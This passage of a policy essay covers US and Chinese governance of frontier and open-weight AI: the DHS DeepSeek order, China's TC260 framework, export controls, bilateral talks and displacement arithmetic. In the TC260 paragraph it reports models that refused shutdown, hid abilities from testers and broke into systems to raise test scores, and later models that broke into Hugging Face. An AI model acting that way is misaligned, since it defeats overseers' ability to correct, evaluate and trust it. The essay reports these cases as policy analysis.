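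David Sacks led the public opposition, writing that the leading closed laboratories wanted the government "to eliminate their open-source competition". Nvidia, Microsoft and the other signers of the open-weights letter made a similar case that week. There was also a practical objection. Uko (2026) pointed out in *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models* that downloadable weights could make a ban nearly impossible to enforce. A ban could still keep large American companies away from Kimi K3, because they have lawyers and auditors, but it would do much less to stop criminal groups, the users who worry security officials most.

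The main decision since then is much narrower. Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Federal Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI From Their Systems* (2026) reports that the Department of Homeland Security ordered civilian agencies to stop buying DeepSeek's products and remove them, along with other companies' products built on them. The order is dated July 24, the day Jensen Huang shared the open-weights letter, but the government didn't publish it until October 20. Agencies can ask for exceptions, and the order doesn't cover national security systems.

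This order excludes DeepSeek under a supply chain law, regardless of what a particular model can do, and places no burden of proof on the company. It also leaves private companies free to run DeepSeek's models and does not name Moonshot, whose model had set off the debate. According to Beijing Review's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026), China's commerce ministry called the ban discriminatory and also objected to recent American sanctions over alleged theft of trade secrets.

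### What Chinese authorities say and require

Only the Chinese government can reliably enforce a rule on Moonshot before it publishes anything. Webster has no doubt that the government could stop the release of weights, so he concludes that it did not consider DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 an unacceptable risk.

Both sides of the argument can quote Xi Jinping's July 17 speech at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. He called for encouraging "open source and openness", but also for ensuring that AI remains secure and controllable, and he ended by asking for better safeguards against loss of control. Webster reads this as an unresolved tension rather than an endorsement of open weights at any risk. He also cautions that safety and security are generally the same word in Mandarin, and that "control" in such speeches can mean more than preventing an AI system from going rogue.

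The government's technical advisers have since been more specific. On September 14 the national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, published a new version of its guidance, under the direction of China's internet regulator. *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) warns that AI has begun to improve itself, and that people might not be able to predict or control the speed and direction of that improvement. It calls for research toward agreed principles on catastrophic risks. It also describes models that refused to shut down, hid their abilities from testers, or broke into real systems to raise their test scores.

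Those passages go further than anything the heads of Zhipu, Moonshot or Alibaba said at the Beijing summit in January. They make it hard to argue that only a few American companies worry about losing control. The committee also accepts a central criticism of open weights, that users can remove a model's safeguards and the developer cannot repair every copy. It criticizes closed models too, because outsiders have trouble auditing them.

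However, the framework is not mandatory, though regulators may use it as a benchmark, according to the legal scholar Wen Yuheng, quoted in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026). Carnegie Endowment (2025) similarly described the previous version as a possible preview of standards and regulations. The committee also names innovation and development as the first priority, so a stricter rule is far from certain.

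China places a burden of proof on companies before they offer a chatbot to the public. A 2023 regulation requires a security assessment for services that could influence public opinion, and a related TC260 standard expects acceptable answers to at least 90 percent of a sample of test questions. But much of what companies must prove concerns political content, and the requirements cover services for people in China. A developer could meet them with a model that readily helps foreign users attack a network.

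On October 16 China's commerce ministry proposed the newest rules, export controls on 23 AI technologies, partly to prevent misuse such as software that writes and modifies its own attacks. The draft would prohibit exports of technology for generating malicious code and restrict those of technology for finding software flaws, according to EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026).

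The exemptions are wide. Chinese companies could still sell access to a controlled model through websites, apps and programming interfaces, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The controls would also exempt technology that is already public, including the published weights of GLM-5.3. Public consultation ended on November 15, but exporters have had to register certain transfers since the day of the proposal.

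ChinaTechNews' *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026) reported that within a week DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered to release models openly and license them abroad. Registration falls far short of affirmative safety, because the draft sorts technologies by type and sets no limit on catastrophic risk. But it gives the Chinese government a checkpoint just before publication, when proof of safety would still be useful for an open model. If officials later asked for safety tests then, they could bind Moonshot and Zhipu far more effectively than EU or California regulators can.

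Webster thinks a cyberattack or a demonstration that a model can help make a pathogen is more likely to persuade them than fear of dissidents, whom the state can already monitor. He also notes that China benefits from being slightly behind. Several Chinese experts told him that if advanced models turn out to be dangerous in new ways, Americans will probably find out first, which would give Beijing time to block its own companies' next releases.

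### Talks between China and the United States

The US and Chinese governments also agreed to start an official dialogue on AI after President Trump visited China in May, ending a two-year gap, according to Concordia AI's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* (2026). In September they set up the dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents with advanced AI. They had previously agreed that humans should control decisions about nuclear weapons.

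None of this requires a developer to prove anything. Bessent said the talks would aim to stop powerful models from spreading to "non-state actors", which is very hard to do if developers release open weights. If both countries meant this literally, China would have to stop publishing its best models and the United States would have to restrict companies such as Meta and Nvidia.

Chinese scholars have suggested smaller steps. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University proposed exchanges on how to evaluate models and joint exercises for AI emergencies. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University supported sharing evaluation methods but said China would not accept "being folded passively" into compliance systems that Washington designed alone. A shared test for hacking ability therefore seems more achievable than an American license for Chinese models, and it could at least help each government see whether the other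 was enforcing its own rules.

China has also founded a World AI Cooperation Organization with 29 members, but Trivium China (2026) doubts that the organization will gain much support, pointing to earlier Chinese-led platforms that were abandoned.

### Whether domestic rules move the danger abroad

If the burden of proof falls only on American companies, users and eventually development may shift to companies that worry less. R Street Institute's *Model Panic* cites the June shutdown of Anthropic's two strongest models as an example. Zhipu released GLM-5.2 the day after the shutdown began, and its founder publicly lamented the restriction. The institute argues that developers in Jakarta or Nairobi will not depend on a model that Washington can turn off.

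It also doubts that restricting one model keeps others from getting the same ability. The security firms Vidoc and Aisle used older open-weight models, some of them running in large numbers at once, to get results comparable to those of Claude Mythos. But both firms searched code in which Anthropic had already reported flaws, and flaws are easier to find when they are known to exist.

The June episode is weak evidence about a general burden of proof because it was a sudden order against one company. A rule that companies could prepare for would disrupt their customers much less. The institute also gives no figure for how many users switched.

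A rough calculation shows when displacement would defeat a rule. Suppose the rule cuts the danger per use of American models by a fraction *a*, but a share *s* of their users moves to foreign models that are *k* times as dangerous as the American ones were before the rule. The total danger still falls if

*s* < *a* / (*k* − 1 + *a*)

If the rule halves the danger and the foreign models are twice as dangerous, the rule helps as long as fewer than a third of users switch to them. If the foreign models are five times as dangerous, the limit is 11 percent. Nobody knows the real values, but the weak safeguards of Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2 suggest that *k* is above 1 for misuse. The formula fits misuse better than loss of control, which depends more on who builds the most capable systems than on how many people use them.

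Supporters of domestic rules can reduce *s* by applying the rule to every seller in the market, foreign or domestic. A Chinese company that offers a chatbot to Americans and an American host would then both need the same proof as Anthropic. American users would gain nothing by switching between legal services, so displacement would come mainly from users abroad and people willing to run weights illegally.

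Chip controls address development more directly. They have helped keep Anthropic and OpenAI in the lead, AsiaOne reports, although Chinese companies are finding workarounds. China is managing its shortage of computing power, according to Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, but this takes resources, including engineering time to adapt models to domestic chips. Tighter controls also make companies more dependent on the Chinese government and readier to follow its priorities, according to an article in Lawfare.

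By making chips scarce, the controls may slow Chinese development, but they may also encourage the kind of release that is hardest to control. Webster notes that Chinese startups lack the chips to serve all their users while training the next model, which makes it attractive to publish a model's weights and let others run it.

An international agreement would deal with displacement best, because its members could restrict trade with countries that stayed out, as members of the CFC agreement did. Until one exists, how much a domestic rule can safely delay development depends partly on the American lead. Public estimates put that lead at three to seven months, which leaves room for a six-week review but not a halt of several years. A delay might also shrink the lead by less than its full length, because Chinese developers that learn from American models would have less to copy.

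There is a case for the United States to act even if China never follows. The most capable known models are American, as were the ones that broke into Hugging Face. If the danger arises inside the laboratory that first reaches a dangerous level of capability, requiring American companies to prove their models safe would cover the most likely place for it. The requirement would also strengthen the American position in the talks, since Washington can hardly ask Beijing to make Moonshot prove its models safe while asking nothing similar of Meta.
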